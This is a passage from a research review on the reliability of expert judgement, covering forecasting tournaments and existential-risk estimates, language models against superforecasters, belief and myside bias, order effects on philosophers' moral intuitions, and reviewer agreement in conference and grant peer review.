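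Superforecasters still work at Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the project. Its recent results also show how hard it is to learn much from a few questions. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares the company's forecasts for 16 American elections with prices on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. The company's average Brier score was 0.086, against Polymarket's 0.101. In Iowa, it gave the Democrat a 52 per cent chance and Polymarket gave him 43 per cent. He won, so the two forecasts scored about 0.23 and 0.32 respectively, though both had put the race close to even. The superforecasters were also more confident than Polymarket about the Democrats who won in Ohio and Michigan. Since a national swing moves many races at once, the 16 results provide much less evidence than 16 independent tests would.

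### Does this show that politics is predictable?

Kahneman and Klein argued that long-range politics lacks the reliable cues that skilled intuition needs. The Good Judgment Project shows that such cues exist over a few months, because otherwise the same people could not have kept forecasting better than others. Political forecasting is therefore possible, at least over a few months.

Frequent scoring probably helped the tournament forecasters, but the lack of it may not be the only reason Tetlock's earlier experts failed. The two studies also differed in their questions, their participants and above all their horizons, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of feedback. The training result suggests that feedback explains only part of the difference. An hour is too short to learn from outcomes, and the volunteers improved because somebody told them which cues to use. Karelaia and Hogarth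 similarly found that information about a task helps more than hearing the results.

A short horizon doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts either. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023), Grossmann and colleagues gave teams of social scientists data on past trends in areas such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias, and asked for monthly forecasts over the following year. On average, the 86 teams in the first round were no more accurate than simple statistical models, such as one that predicts the historical average, or the pooled guesses of members of the public. The year began in May 2020, early in the pandemic, when theories about normal times were less likely to hold. Teams did better if they had expertise in the particular topic, came from several disciplines, kept their models simple and relied on past data.

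Most of these scientists study why people differ or how they respond in experiments, which takes different skills from predicting what a national average will be next March. The result is therefore more another case of fractionated expertise than an embarrassment for social science. Still, a psychologist's confident explanation of polarisation is poor evidence that she can predict whether it will rise.

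We can learn little from this about forecasts for 2060 or 2100. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) write that forecasting tournaments are badly suited to estimating the risk of human extinction, because feedback on accuracy is slow and it is hard to find near-term events that can stand in for the distant ones.

### Four months of argument about extinction

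In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. From June to October they made forecasts, wrote down their reasons, and revised both as they discussed them in teams.

The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to award prizes, so they offered bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts. The second bonus rewards knowledge of the group's opinion, so if the whole group is biased, the money goes to whoever best predicts its biased forecasts.

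Experts and superforecasters disagreed a lot about the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent and of extinction at 6 per cent. The median superforecaster put them at 9 per cent and 1 per cent. The two groups disagreed most about AI, where the specialists put the risk of extinction at 3 per cent and the superforecasters at 0.38 per cent.

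In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report that months of discussion did not materially move either side, which would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence impartially. They suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when there was less danger of being proved wrong. As evidence, they point out that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

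Some participants gave more mundane explanations in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. They complained that they had to argue in written threads with mostly anonymous teammates and often waited more than a week for a reply. About 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. The discussion also covered 59 questions, which left little time for the few assumptions that mattered most. A format without these problems might have changed more minds.

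A smaller follow-up dealt with some of these problems. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who disagreed about AI and gave them eight weeks of structured discussion on that subject alone. The worried participants put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. The participants then looked for cruxes, meaning questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. This seems the right approach, since it turns part of an argument about 2100 into something people can score. But it works only as far as the two sides agree on what the near-term events would show.

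The way the question is asked may also affect the estimates. When the institute surveyed the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5 per cent among people who answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million among those who answered in odds after seeing examples of very unlikely events. Experts and superforecasters have more settled views and more practice with probabilities, so the wording probably affects them less, but the institute had not tested this. Until somebody does, it is hard to know how much of the difference between 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent is a difference in belief.

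### What the first results showed

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have since been settled. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's forecasts, but still no more accurate than the algorithm that continued the trend.

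Both groups badly underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the probability that each assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best AI score on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best AI score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
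| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better here, but the superforecasters did better on the climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts may simply tend to expect fast progress in the technologies they study. That would explain both results, and the experts' success here would then be little reason to trust them more about AI risk.

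The AI results are relevant to the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk, because part of their case was that powerful AI was a long way off. When the organisers asked them to suppose that human-level AI would arrive by 2070, their estimate for 2100 more than quadrupled, to about 1 per cent. So by their own reasoning they should now be more worried, but still less worried than the specialists were. The remaining disagreement is about what very capable AI would do and whether people could stop it, and a mathematics benchmark provides little evidence about either.

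The most discouraging result is that short-term accuracy gave little guidance about whom to trust on the long term. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of the various long-term risks, so accurate forecasters were about as alarmed as inaccurate ones. More questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent.

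### Language models against superforecasters

Language models have caught up or very nearly caught up with superforecasters on short-range questions. The longest-running comparison is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute also runs. Its questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have seen the answers in training. In the first round, in 2024, expert human forecasters clearly beat the best model. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* used a model run from October 2025 and put the superforecasters' lead at 0.017 Brier points. It estimated that this lead equals a year of model progress, and projected parity for November 2026.

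Parity seems to have come a few months early. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, has several language models search for recent news, break each question into smaller ones and combine their forecasts. It also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Three months earlier, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026), superforecasters had led the nearest AI on those questions by 80.3 points to 75.8.

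Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the matter, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters last took part in 2024. The models have since answered newer questions, so the institute has to estimate statistically how the humans would have done on them. The institute acknowledges that this estimate gets less reliable with time and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, raises a different problem with the market questions. ForecastBench gives its forecasters the current market price, and anyone who copies it will do quite well. By 11 August, 442 of the forecasters with enough settled questions had scored worse than the price they were given, and none had reliably beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Parity between them on these questions therefore mostly means that neither adds much information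 to the market price.

Metaculus, a forecasting site, offers a cleaner test because people and AI systems answer the same questions during the same period, and the AI systems can't see the human forecasts. Metaculus compares the combined forecasts of ten professional forecasters with those of the ten best bots. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026, over 99 shared questions. In the summer round they scored −0.26, as Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). That difference is far too small to show the professionals were really ahead, although people still took the top four individual places.

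Whether the bots' skill will carry over to harder questions depends partly on how they forecast. In 2025, Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, doubted that models could compete. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says he now thinks subjective judgement matters less in forecasting than he once believed. People often rely on it because a proper analysis would take too long, but a model can do a week of his research in half an hour and base almost every step on how often similar things have happened. For one question, his company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

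That method needs a record of similar events, which exists for elections and share prices but is almost absent for human extinction or the arrival of machines more capable than people. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and asks how far this success will extend to other kinds. One of his examples is the conditional forecast, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Only one party wins, so nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Arguments about research strategy and AI policy often depend on such forecasts. Long-range forecasts by AI are just as untested, since ForecastBench has existed only since 2024 and cannot yet have scored a forecast made ten years ahead.

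## Can one person tell a good argument from a bad one?

Psychologists can test how well people judge deductions without waiting to see what happens, because logic determines which ones are valid. Suppose that no addictive things are inexpensive, and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. Does it follow that some cigarettes are not addictive? Does it follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes?

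The first conclusion follows from the premises, because if nothing cheap is addictive, the cheap cigarettes can't be. The conclusion sounds false, but if it is false, at least one premise must be false too. The second conclusion is obviously true, but it doesn't follow. If expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things, both premises could still be true, but every addictive thing would be a cigarette.

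*On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) tested students at an English polytechnic on arguments of this kind. Most of the students read them inside short passages about current affairs, such as attempts to reduce smoking. They had to assume that everything in the passage was true and decide whether the conclusion followed. The table shows how often they accepted the conclusion.

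| Argument | First experiment (24 students) | Second experiment (64 students) | Third experiment (32 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logically valid, believable conclusion | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Logically valid, unbelievable conclusion | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 8% | 13% | 6% |

The students accepted more valid arguments than invalid ones overall, so they did respond to logic. But they were much more likely to accept an argument if they believed its conclusion, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. For the third experiment, Evans and colleagues rewrote the instructions to stress that students should answer yes only if the conclusion followed from the passage. The students still accepted two-thirds of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

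The students were also inconsistent. In the third experiment, each student judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Of the 16 who accepted one of them, 9 accepted the other, and of the 16 who rejected it, 8 accepted the other. So a student's verdict on one argument barely predicted her verdict on another equally valid one. Evans and colleagues took this as evidence that logic and belief compete within each person, rather than that some students are logical and others aren't.

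Psychologists disagree about how belief has this effect. Some think people accept a conclusion they like without checking the logic, and check it only when they dislike the conclusion. Others think people misunderstand the task and accept a believable conclusion because the premises allow it, even though they don't guarantee it. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, a meta-analysis, casts some doubt on the first explanation. It found that believability doesn't generally change how well people distinguish valid arguments from invalid ones, but mostly makes them more willing to accept both.

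Logic can also interfere with judgements about whether a conclusion is believable. *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity* describes experiments in which people had to judge believability quickly and could ignore the logic. They were slower and made more mistakes when a believable conclusion was invalid or an unbelievable one was valid. So people seem to notice logical structure even when they aren't trying to, and they misjudge arguments partly because they give it too little weight.

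### Myside bias and intelligence

Myside bias is the tendency to find and favour reasons that support one's own side. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West told some American students that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in another vehicle, and asked whether the United States should ban it. About 78 per cent said yes. The researchers gave other students the same statistics about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and asked whether Germany should ban it. Only about 51 per cent said yes.

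Stanovich and West found very little evidence that intelligent people are less biased towards their own side. In 2007 they reported two experiments with more than 1,400 students, who rated factual claims that were awkward for some of them, such as, for smokers, a claim about the harm of smoking. Students with higher cognitive ability were about as biased as the rest.

Intelligence does help with syllogisms like the one about cigarettes. *How does reasoning influence intentionality attribution in the case of side effects?* uses such problems to measure reasoning ability, because people who reason well tend to solve them. However, the instructions for a syllogism tell people to set their beliefs aside, and somebody reading an essay about immigration or AI risk gets no such instruction. Intelligent people are better at setting their beliefs aside when asked, but they don't seem to do it much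 more often unprompted. Intelligence may even make it easier for them to think of objections to an essay they dislike.

### Judging one's own arguments

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tricked people into judging their own arguments. They had 237 Americans solve five short logic problems online and write down a reason for each answer. The participants then saw each problem again, next to an answer and a reason that seemed to come from somebody else, and could change their answers. For one problem, the answer and reason were actually the participant's own, and the experimenters told the participant that she had given a different answer.

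About half of the participants later said they had noticed. The others rejected their own argument 56 per cent of the time. They were fairly discriminating, rejecting 66 per cent of their arguments for wrong answers and 41 per cent of those for right ones. A second experiment with 174 people had similar results (69 and 43 per cent).

The second experiment also tested whether people notice their mistakes while writing an argument. Participants gave a quick, intuitive answer, then had to justify it and could change it. On the problem that the experimenters would later manipulate, 141 kept their answer and 23 changed it. Participants abandoned 13 per cent of right answers and 17 per cent of wrong ones, not a significant difference. Having to give a reason therefore did little to help them find their errors.

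In the first experiment, the share of correct answers among people who missed the trick rose from 41 to 62 per cent. This is less impressive than it looks, because one of the two answers in front of them was always correct, so they could have reached 50 per cent by guessing. The difference in rejection rates is better evidence that they could tell good arguments from bad. Discover also points out that the people who noticed the trick tended to have done well on the problems, so those who missed it may not have been paying much attention.

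The swap also changed two things at once, because the argument now seemed to come from a stranger and contradicted what the participant took to be her own answer. Trouche and colleagues think the disagreement matters more, and that people also judge a stranger's argument superficially if they like its conclusion. The belief bias experiments support this view, because those students had not written the arguments they accepted so easily.

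### Is reasoning for arguing?

To explain this pattern, the cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber proposed in 2011 that human reasoning evolved mainly for exchanging arguments with other people, not for helping a lone thinker find the truth. If so, it makes sense to begin with a weak argument, because it takes little effort and may be enough. If it isn't, the other person will say what is wrong with it. Listeners should be more careful, because accepting a bad argument could leave them with a false belief. Mercier and Sperber therefore expect people to be lazy and one-sided when they produce arguments, but fairly good at assessing arguments from people they disagree with. Their theory can also explain why groups often do better than individuals on logic problems.

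One objection to this theory is that people can judge other people's arguments strictly but inaccurately. The participants who thought they were reading a stranger's argument still rejected about two in five of the good ones, and students in Evans and colleagues' study rejected about half of the valid arguments whose conclusions they disbelieved. Some people also reason well alone, as when a mathematician finds a mistake in her own proof. And laziness doesn't need an evolutionary purpose, since people avoid effort in many tasks that have nothing to do with debate.

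The experiments also used problems with demonstrably right answers, and people may be worse at assessing arguments about questions without such answers. Trouche and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers secretly reversed some of people's answers to a questionnaire about morality. More than half of the participants often missed the change and gave coherent, detailed arguments for the opposite of what they had first said. If they could argue so easily for either side, someone's fluent defence of a moral view is little evidence that she has good reasons for it, or even that she held it before.

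Mercier and Sperber's evolutionary story is uncertain, but even if it is wrong, an author's confidence in her argument is poor evidence that the argument is good. An opponent who has read it carefully is more likely than she is to find the flaw, though the opponent's overall verdict may be too harsh.

### Fluency, length and confidence

Readers also respond to features of an argument that have little to do with its quality. One is fluency, or how easy the argument is to take in. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in different colours on a white background. People were more likely to judge a statement true if its colour made it easy to read.

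Length can have a similar effect. In 1984 Richard Petty and John Cacioppo asked students to read either three or nine arguments for requiring final-year students to pass an extra exam. Students who thought the exam might affect them were persuaded mostly by strong arguments. Those who thought it was many years away found nine arguments more persuasive than three, even when the arguments were weak.

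Confidence is misleading because people who sound certain are often overconfident. Paul Price and Eric Stone showed people the forecasts of two imaginary financial advisers, one well calibrated and one who gave more extreme probabilities than his record justified. People tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and thought he knew more.

These cues are of some use, because someone who understands a subject can often explain it clearly, has more to say about it and has more reason to be confident. But a good writer can also make a bad argument fluent, and anyone can make it longer. A reader who never learns which arguments were right can't find out how much weight the cues deserve, or notice when they stop working.

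Not every irrelevant feature misleads people. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe an experiment in which people seemed to evaluate equally strong arguments the same way, whether the source was highly trusted or highly distrusted. Mercier and Sperber think a speaker's reputation affects how hard people try to understand an argument, but not how they judge it once they have made the effort. For example, a competent mathematician will find a proof equally convincing whatever its author's reputation.

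Expertise can also protect people from a false cue. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings and added irrelevant information about the brain to some of them. Members of the public and students on a neuroscience course found the explanations more satisfying with this information, especially when the explanations were bad. Neuroscientists were not misled, because they knew what the information could and couldn't explain.

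### The expertise defence

If knowledge of the brain keeps neuroscientists from being swayed by irrelevant facts about the brain, philosophical training might keep philosophers from being swayed by irrelevant features of philosophical arguments. This matters because philosophers often test a theory by imagining a case and asking what seems true of it, as when they use the stopped clock to test a definition of knowledge. In the early 2000s, researchers began to collect ordinary people's reactions to such cases, and found that the reactions depended on things that shouldn't matter, such as the order in which people read the cases.

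Timothy Williamson and others replied that these experiments had tested the wrong people. Law students learn to apply legal concepts to hypothetical cases, and nobody would evaluate legal reasoning by polling people who had never studied law. Williamson thinks that philosophy students acquire a similar skill, and that critics have to show that it doesn't help. Tobia et al. point out that this argument, known as the expertise defence, succeeds only if philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's and are less influenced by irrelevant factors.

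Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether people's judgements of two versions of the trolley problem depend on which they read first. In Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push someone in front of the boxcar. Philosophers rated the two actions as equally good or bad 73 per cent of the time if they read Push first, but 54 per cent of the time if they read Switch first. The figures for other academics were similar, at 71 and 55 per cent. According to Schwitzgebel (2011), the difference was, if anything, larger among the 91 participants with a philosophy doctorate and a competence or specialism in ethics (75 and 50 per cent).

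The order also seemed to affect which principles philosophers accepted. After reading the cases, participants said whether they agreed with the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect of pursuing it. The doctrine is a standard explanation of why Push is worse than Switch. Schwitzgebel (2012) reports that 62 per cent of the philosophers who read Switch first endorsed it, compared with 46 per cent of those who read Push first. He concluded that some philosophers were choosing principles to justify verdicts that the order had helped produce.

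Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, then tested whether reflection would help philosophers resist the effect of the order in which cases were presented. They compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of each group had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were asked to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. These participants took about twice as long over the trolley cases, but the order affected them just as much. It also had no less effect on philosophers who said they were experts on these cases or already had a stable opinion about them. Among professors specialising in ethics, 56 per cent rated the cases equally when Switch came second, compared with 26 per cent when it came first.

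The same philosophers also read about a disaster, such as a disease that would kill 800 people. They could choose a programme that would certainly save 200, or a gamble with a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. When the options gave the number of people who would be saved, 32 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble. When equivalent options gave the number who would die, 79 per cent chose it. Other academics shifted slightly less, from 43 to 83 per cent.

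### How bad are these results for philosophers?

The disaster result may be less damning than it looks. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so some philosophers may have thought them equally good. Since they had to choose one, letting the wording break the tie would not be a serious mistake. Or people may have read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", which would make the safe option better in that version. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that in that case people should have made the same choice whether a scenario came first or second. Instead, their second choice moved towards the one the first scenario had encouraged.

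The trolley result is harder to explain as a tie, because participants rated each action on a seven-point scale and could give both the same score. But Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood object that people may learn something from the first case that rightly changes their view of the second. Schwitzgebel (2015) doubts that experts learn anything new from such famous examples in a few minutes. He also points to the principle that participants assessed at the end, by which time everyone had read the same cases and should have learned the same things. The 2012 results supported that reply, but the later experiment did not repeat the effect of order on the principle. In it, 59 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after reading Switch first, and 62 per cent after reading it second. The evidence that order affects philosophers' verdicts on cases is therefore much stronger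 than the evidence that it affects their principles.

Regina Rini has a different objection. She suspects that the philosophers who were affected by the order of the questions had no settled view, which is harmless as long as they don't build theories on these intuitions. An expert who is simply remembering her view shouldn't be affected by the order. Peter Singer, for example, wouldn't need to think about whether it is consistent to save a drowning child while giving nothing to the distant poor, because he has been answering that question for decades. Schwitzgebel replies that people who reported a stable opinion were affected no less. Rini doesn't think that settles it, since few professionals like to call their own opinions unstable. Testing philosophers who have relied on a particular intuition in print would be more informative, though there may be too few of them.

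Some later evidence is slightly more favourable to philosophers. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021) tested moral philosophers and members of the public for five biases. In one scenario, a man on a pier can save five swimmers from a shark by making a noise, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Some participants read that the noise would result in the five being saved, and others that it would result in the fisherman being killed. The wording made a significant difference to the public's judgements but not to the philosophers'. However, the wording of a problem like the one about the disease affected both groups.

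Across all five scenarios, the philosophers were somewhat less biased, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. When Schwitzgebel asked, Wiegmann acknowledged that the shark result would not be significant after correcting for testing five effects, though he still expects it to hold up. Even if it does, philosophers can't tell by introspection which biases they avoid, so they would need experiments to know when to trust their own judgement.

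The problems extend beyond trolleys and sharks. *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (2011) found that, among people with verifiable expertise in the free will debate, extraversion helped predict whether they judged free will compatible with determinism. Extraversion has no bearing on whether the two are compatible, so at least some of the experts' disagreement seems to have come from something other than the arguments.

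### Would more training help?

In 2010 Jonathan Weinberg and three colleagues argued that we shouldn't have expected philosophical training to improve intuitions. Their reason, as Rini summarises it in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, is that the training doesn't provide the right sort of experience. A philosopher who feels it is wrong to push the man finds out whether her colleagues feel the same, but not whether she is right.

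Philosophers could have acquired better intuitions in some other way, for example by learning sharper concepts or better theories. But defenders have to explain how these would stop the order of two stories from affecting someone's judgement. They also have to explain how we know that the theories are better, if philosophers have tested them mainly against their own intuitions. The main reason for assuming that philosophers' intuitions are good is the analogy with fields where practice is known to help. This argument removes that reason, though it doesn't prove that the intuitions are bad.

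The analogy is more convincing for other parts of philosophy. *Philosophical expertise under the microscope* (2020) argues that we can partly vindicate the expertise defence if we distinguish the different things philosophers do. Schwitzgebel and Cushman themselves cite evidence that philosophers do unusually well on puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and Deanna Kuhn's finding that philosophy graduate students were much better than other groups, including schoolteachers, at evaluating arguments and evidence. Training may not be the cause, since clever or careful people may be more likely to choose philosophy, but where the skill came from doesn't matter much to someone who only wants to know whose judgement to trust.

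Philosophers rate themselves a bit higher than this evidence supports. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a global survey, found that they widely believe they are better than other people at analysing moral problems. Most also believe they are better at judging what is right, and tend to see the two abilities as going together. The experiments give some support to the belief about analysis and very little to the belief about judging what is right.

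### What disagreement implies

Disagreement alone limits how accurate philosophers can be on average. When experts divide among incompatible answers to a question, their average accuracy is the share who accept the true answer, which can't be higher than the share who accept the most popular one. If they split evenly between two answers, at most half of them are right, and none are if both answers are wrong.

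This limit is low for several questions in the 2020 PhilPapers survey. About 42 per cent of respondents accepted or leaned towards nominalism, which denies that abstract objects such as numbers exist, and 38 per cent towards Platonism, which says they do. So at most 53 per cent of those who chose one of these two views can be right. On whether the mind is physical, 52 per cent said yes and 32 per cent said no, which gives a limit of 62 per cent. Respondents agreed more about the trolley problem, where 63 per cent would divert the trolley and 13 per cent would not.

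The limit applies to the average, so some experts may still be good judges, but that doesn't help an outsider who can't tell which ones they are. If she picks an expert at random on a question where experts are evenly split between two answers, she has at most a 50 per cent chance of getting the right one.

An even split also makes it unlikely that most philosophers are modestly good at the question and reached their views independently. If each of 1,000 philosophers independently had a 60 per cent chance of being right, the share who were right would nearly always be between 57 and 63 per cent. A split close to 50–50 means either that their typical chance of being right is close to half or lower, or that they tend to make the same mistakes, for example because many of them learned from the same teachers.

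Asking only specialists can introduce a different bias. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, about 72 per cent of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards belief in God, compared with about 15 per cent of the main sample. The specialists may have found arguments that other philosophers don't know. But religious people are also more likely to want to study the philosophy of religion, so we can't assume that the specialists' majority view is the result of impartial study.

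None of this gives us an average accuracy for philosophy as a whole. Surveys mostly ask about questions that philosophers still dispute, and leave out points that nearly everyone accepts, such as that people can have true beliefs without knowledge. Some disputes may also have no single right answer, because the two sides mean different things by a term such as "free will" or because the question is partly about what to value, and it would be a mistake to score one side of those as wrong. But that doesn't make expert verdicts on them any more useful to rely on, since experts can't provide the right answer if there isn't one.

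### Do philosophers agree about arguments?

A more hopeful reply is that philosophers agree far more about which arguments are good than about which conclusions are true. Cooper and colleagues and Carlsmith both suggest something like this, as described earlier. For example, in 1963 Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper with two counterexamples to the view that knowledge is justified true belief. Most philosophers who work on knowledge soon accepted that he had refuted it, although they still don't agree on what knowledge is.

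Philosophers also take some arguments seriously while rejecting their conclusions. Frank Jackson imagined a scientist, Mary, who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn something new, which suggests that not all facts are physical. Jackson later decided the conclusion was false. Philosophers still teach the argument, and those who think the mind is physical still feel they have to explain where it goes wrong.

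Examples like these are easy to find because philosophers remember their successes, so we can't use them to estimate how often people agree about the arguments in ordinary papers. A better test is to ask philosophers with opposing views to rate the same arguments, as Helen De Cruz did with arguments about the existence of God. Theists rated the arguments for God's existence as stronger than atheists did, and atheists gave higher ratings to the arguments against. Myside bias could explain this, but some of the philosophers may hold their beliefs because they found the arguments for them strong.

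Asking a judge to separate her verdict on an argument from her view of its conclusion therefore doesn't guarantee that she can. The question "How strong is this argument?" leaves plenty of room for belief bias, because a theist and an atheist can find different premises plausible. Narrower questions, such as whether the argument assumes its own conclusion, leave less. Cooper and colleagues' 2025 ratings allow a more direct test, because several people rated the same arguments.

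## How far do expert reviewers agree about research, and what does agreement show?

Peer review is the best-measured case of experts judging intellectual work. Before a journal or conference publishes a paper, other researchers in the field read it and recommend whether to accept it. Funders use similar reviewers to choose between grant proposals. Usually nobody can look up the right decision, but organisers can give the same paper to two sets of reviewers and compare their decisions.

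### Two committees, one paper

NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, has twice tested how far reviewers agree by having two independent committees review the same submissions. In 2014 the organisers picked about a tenth of the submissions at random for this test (Cortes and Lawrence, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). The 2021 organisers repeated it with more papers and didn't tell the reviewers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) compares the two years.

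| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that both committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| The same figure if both had drawn lots | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about 50% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The second row can only be interpreted alongside the third. Each committee in 2021 accepted about 22.7 per cent of the papers. Two committees accepting papers at random at that rate would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1 per cent, of them. The real committees disagreed only about a third less often than that.

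Many of the disputed papers were borderline. The 2021 disagreement rate falls from 23 to 16 per cent if we count decisions that a committee marked as close calls as agreement. But on 24 papers, the two committees reached unanimous but opposite verdicts. Reviewers on those committees would have had good reason to feel confident, since all their colleagues agreed with them.

Hurried reading can't fully explain why reviewers disagree, because authors disagree even about papers they know very well. Co-authors disagreed about a third of the time when Beygelzimer and colleagues asked them to rank their joint papers.

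More recently, Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used a statistical model to simulate a second committee for papers at ICLR, another large machine learning conference, and estimated that the two committees would disagree on 20 to 25 per cent of the papers. This estimate may be too low, since the model predicted less disagreement for NeurIPS 2021 than the experiment found, at least if each paper had four reviewers.

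Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, estimate that the correlation between two reviewers' first-round scores for the same ICLR paper fell from 0.27 in 2023 to 0.19 in 2027. Up to 2025, reviewers of the same paper disagreed no more than before, but the papers' scores had moved closer together, so the same amount of disagreement had a larger effect on their ranking. The correlation therefore depends on how varied the papers are as well as on how careful the reviewers are.

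### Grants and journals

In 1981 Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon ran a similar test on grant proposals. They sent new reviewers 150 proposals that had been submitted to the US National Science Foundation, 50 in each of three fields, half of them funded. They then ranked the proposals in each field by the old scores and by the new ones. A quarter of the proposals were in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other. They concluded that whether a proposal was funded depended about half on luck.

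Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, thought this was an exaggeration. The average scores from the two sets of reviewers correlated at between 0.60 and 0.66, and he argued that counting reversals made the disagreement look more dramatic without adding information. The count also ignored the reviewers' comments, which the foundation's officials read. Harnad has a point, since drawing lots would have reversed the decisions on half of the proposals. Compared with chance, these reviewers agreed better than the NeurIPS committees did, although the two headline figures look alike.

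A later study of grant applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, was more discouraging. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications and found no agreement about their quality. An application's rating seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on what it proposed. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports that each reviewer scored consistently, but that reviewers differed in the score they gave for a given number of weaknesses.

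However, all 25 applications were good enough to win funding in the end. Reviewers who can easily tell strong applications from weak ones may still disagree about which of the strong ones are best. *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, by Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, examines 72 biomedical applications from another programme. The reliability of a single reviewer was about 0.4 over the full range of applications, but the estimates of reliability for the best applications alone were low and sometimes zero.

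A narrow range of quality among proposals probably doesn't fully explain low agreement either. In another experiment, 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH proposals, half of which had been funded, and agreement was still low.

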